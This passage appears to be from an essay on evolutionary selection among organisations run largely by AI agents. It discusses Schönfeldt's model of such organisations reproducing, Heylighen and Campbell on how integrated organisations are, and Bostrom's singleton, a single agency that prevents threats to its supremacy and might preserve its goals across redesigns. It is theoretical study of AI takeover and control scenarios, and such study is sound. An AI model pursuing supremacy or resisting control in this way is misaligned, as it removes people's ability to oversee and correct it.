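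Schönfeldt describes such an organisation. People and AI agents would work like colleagues, and the agents would learn from the people. To reproduce, the organisation would copy the agents, along with its structure and knowledge, and then hire and train people wherever it still needed them. Organisations that earned too little could not afford to reproduce. Schönfeldt thinks that those with closer cooperation and a sharper division of labour would do better, so their members would come to depend on one another more. The same might happen in political or religious organisations.

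This short theoretical argument has preliminary conclusions and has not yet been tested on real organisations. It is also not independent support for Rainey, who thanks Schönfeldt for ideas about how business structures might evolve.

Reproduction can be hard to tell from growth. A chain that opens 50 identical shops has grown, much as an aspen does when its roots send up new stems. The shops are offspring only if each can survive the parent company's failure and open more shops itself. If the head office can move money between shops and close any of them, selection acts mostly on the chain as a whole.

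People also fit this scheme less well than AI agents do. Schönfeldt argues that a successful organisation increases the evolutionary fitness of its members. This makes sense for AI agents, because each new organisation contains copies of them. But employees do not have more children when their employer opens another site, and the new site hires different people. Selection could therefore change the agents and the organisation's structure quickly, while the people would change mainly through hiring and training.

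A company's boundaries are vague too. Heylighen and Campbell (1995), in *Selection of Organization at the Social Level*, ask whether an employee watching television at home still belongs to the company. They find human organisations "fuzzier" than cells or ant nests, and argue that continuing competition among members keeps human organisations weakly integrated. An organisation made up mostly of AI agents could have clearer boundaries, since an agent need not have a life outside it. Such organisations might become evolutionary individuals more easily than ones that depend on people.

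### A single collective

Competition among collectives can leave all of them worse off. Heylighen and Campbell give the example of trees in a forest, which grow tall to avoid one another's shade. Together they get no more sunlight than short trees would, but they use more resources and are more likely to blow down. Integrated AI systems could similarly spend more and more on winning customers from one another.

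The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004), in *The future of human evolution*, considers a much worse outcome, in which unguided evolution might continue to produce complex and intelligent organisations while eliminating every kind of being that people care about. He argues that, under certain conditions, the only remedy would be a globally coordinated policy that changes which traits lead to success.

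A singleton could carry out such a policy. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. It could prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and control the major features of its domain. LessWrong's entry on singletons also suggests that one could restrain evolutionary pressures.

A singleton can change which traits succeed without ending selection. Suppose that some AI systems spend everything on growth and expand by 10% a year, while others spend part of their income on things people value and expand by 8%. If the two kinds start out equal, the second kind falls to 14% of the total after 100 years. If a singleton taxes the first kind so that it grows by only 7%, the second kind instead rises to 72%. Selection then favours the traits the singleton wants, much as selective breeding favours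 the traits a breeder wants.

A singleton by definition has no rivals at its own level, so selection cannot act among singletons. But a singleton need not be one mind or one evolutionary individual. Bostrom (1998), in a mailing-list message titled *Re: SI: Singleton and programming*, says it could contain many independent minds. If it copied some of those minds more than others, and the copies inherited the traits that led to this, selection would act inside the singleton.

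Bostrom's definition includes the power to prevent internal threats, so a world government that lost control to its own parts would no longer be a singleton. The definition leaves open whether a real government or AI system could keep such control indefinitely. Animals have evolved strong defences against cancer because, over many generations, those with weak defences left fewer young. A singleton would have no such history of competition among singletons, and no other singleton could replace it if its controls failed, so it would have to find the weaknesses in those controls in advance.

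Distance could also divide a singleton. A message takes more than four years to reach the nearest star beyond the Sun, so one that settled other star systems could not supervise them closely. If the settlements made their own decisions and founded further settlements, selection would again have many collectives to act on.

Drift would also work differently in a singleton. In the Moran model, a new trait with no effect on fitness has a 1/N chance of taking over a population of N, which is 100% when N is 1. So any accidental change that spreads throughout a lone system without destroying it becomes universal, whether good or bad, and no competitor still has the earlier version.

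A singleton could protect its stored instructions by keeping several copies and comparing them. If each of three copies independently has a 1% chance of an error at a particular point, the chance that at least two are wrong there is about 0.03%. More copies and regular repairs would reduce the risk much further. But the singleton could still gradually come to interpret the same instructions differently as its memories and circumstances changed.

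The singleton could also redesign itself deliberately. It could test several designs internally and keep the best, but a flaw in its own tests could pass into every later version. If each redesign has a 99.9% chance of preserving a particular goal, the chance that the goal survives 1,000 redesigns is only 37%. To raise that chance to 99%, the singleton would have to reduce the risk of losing the goal to about 1 in 100,000 per redesign.
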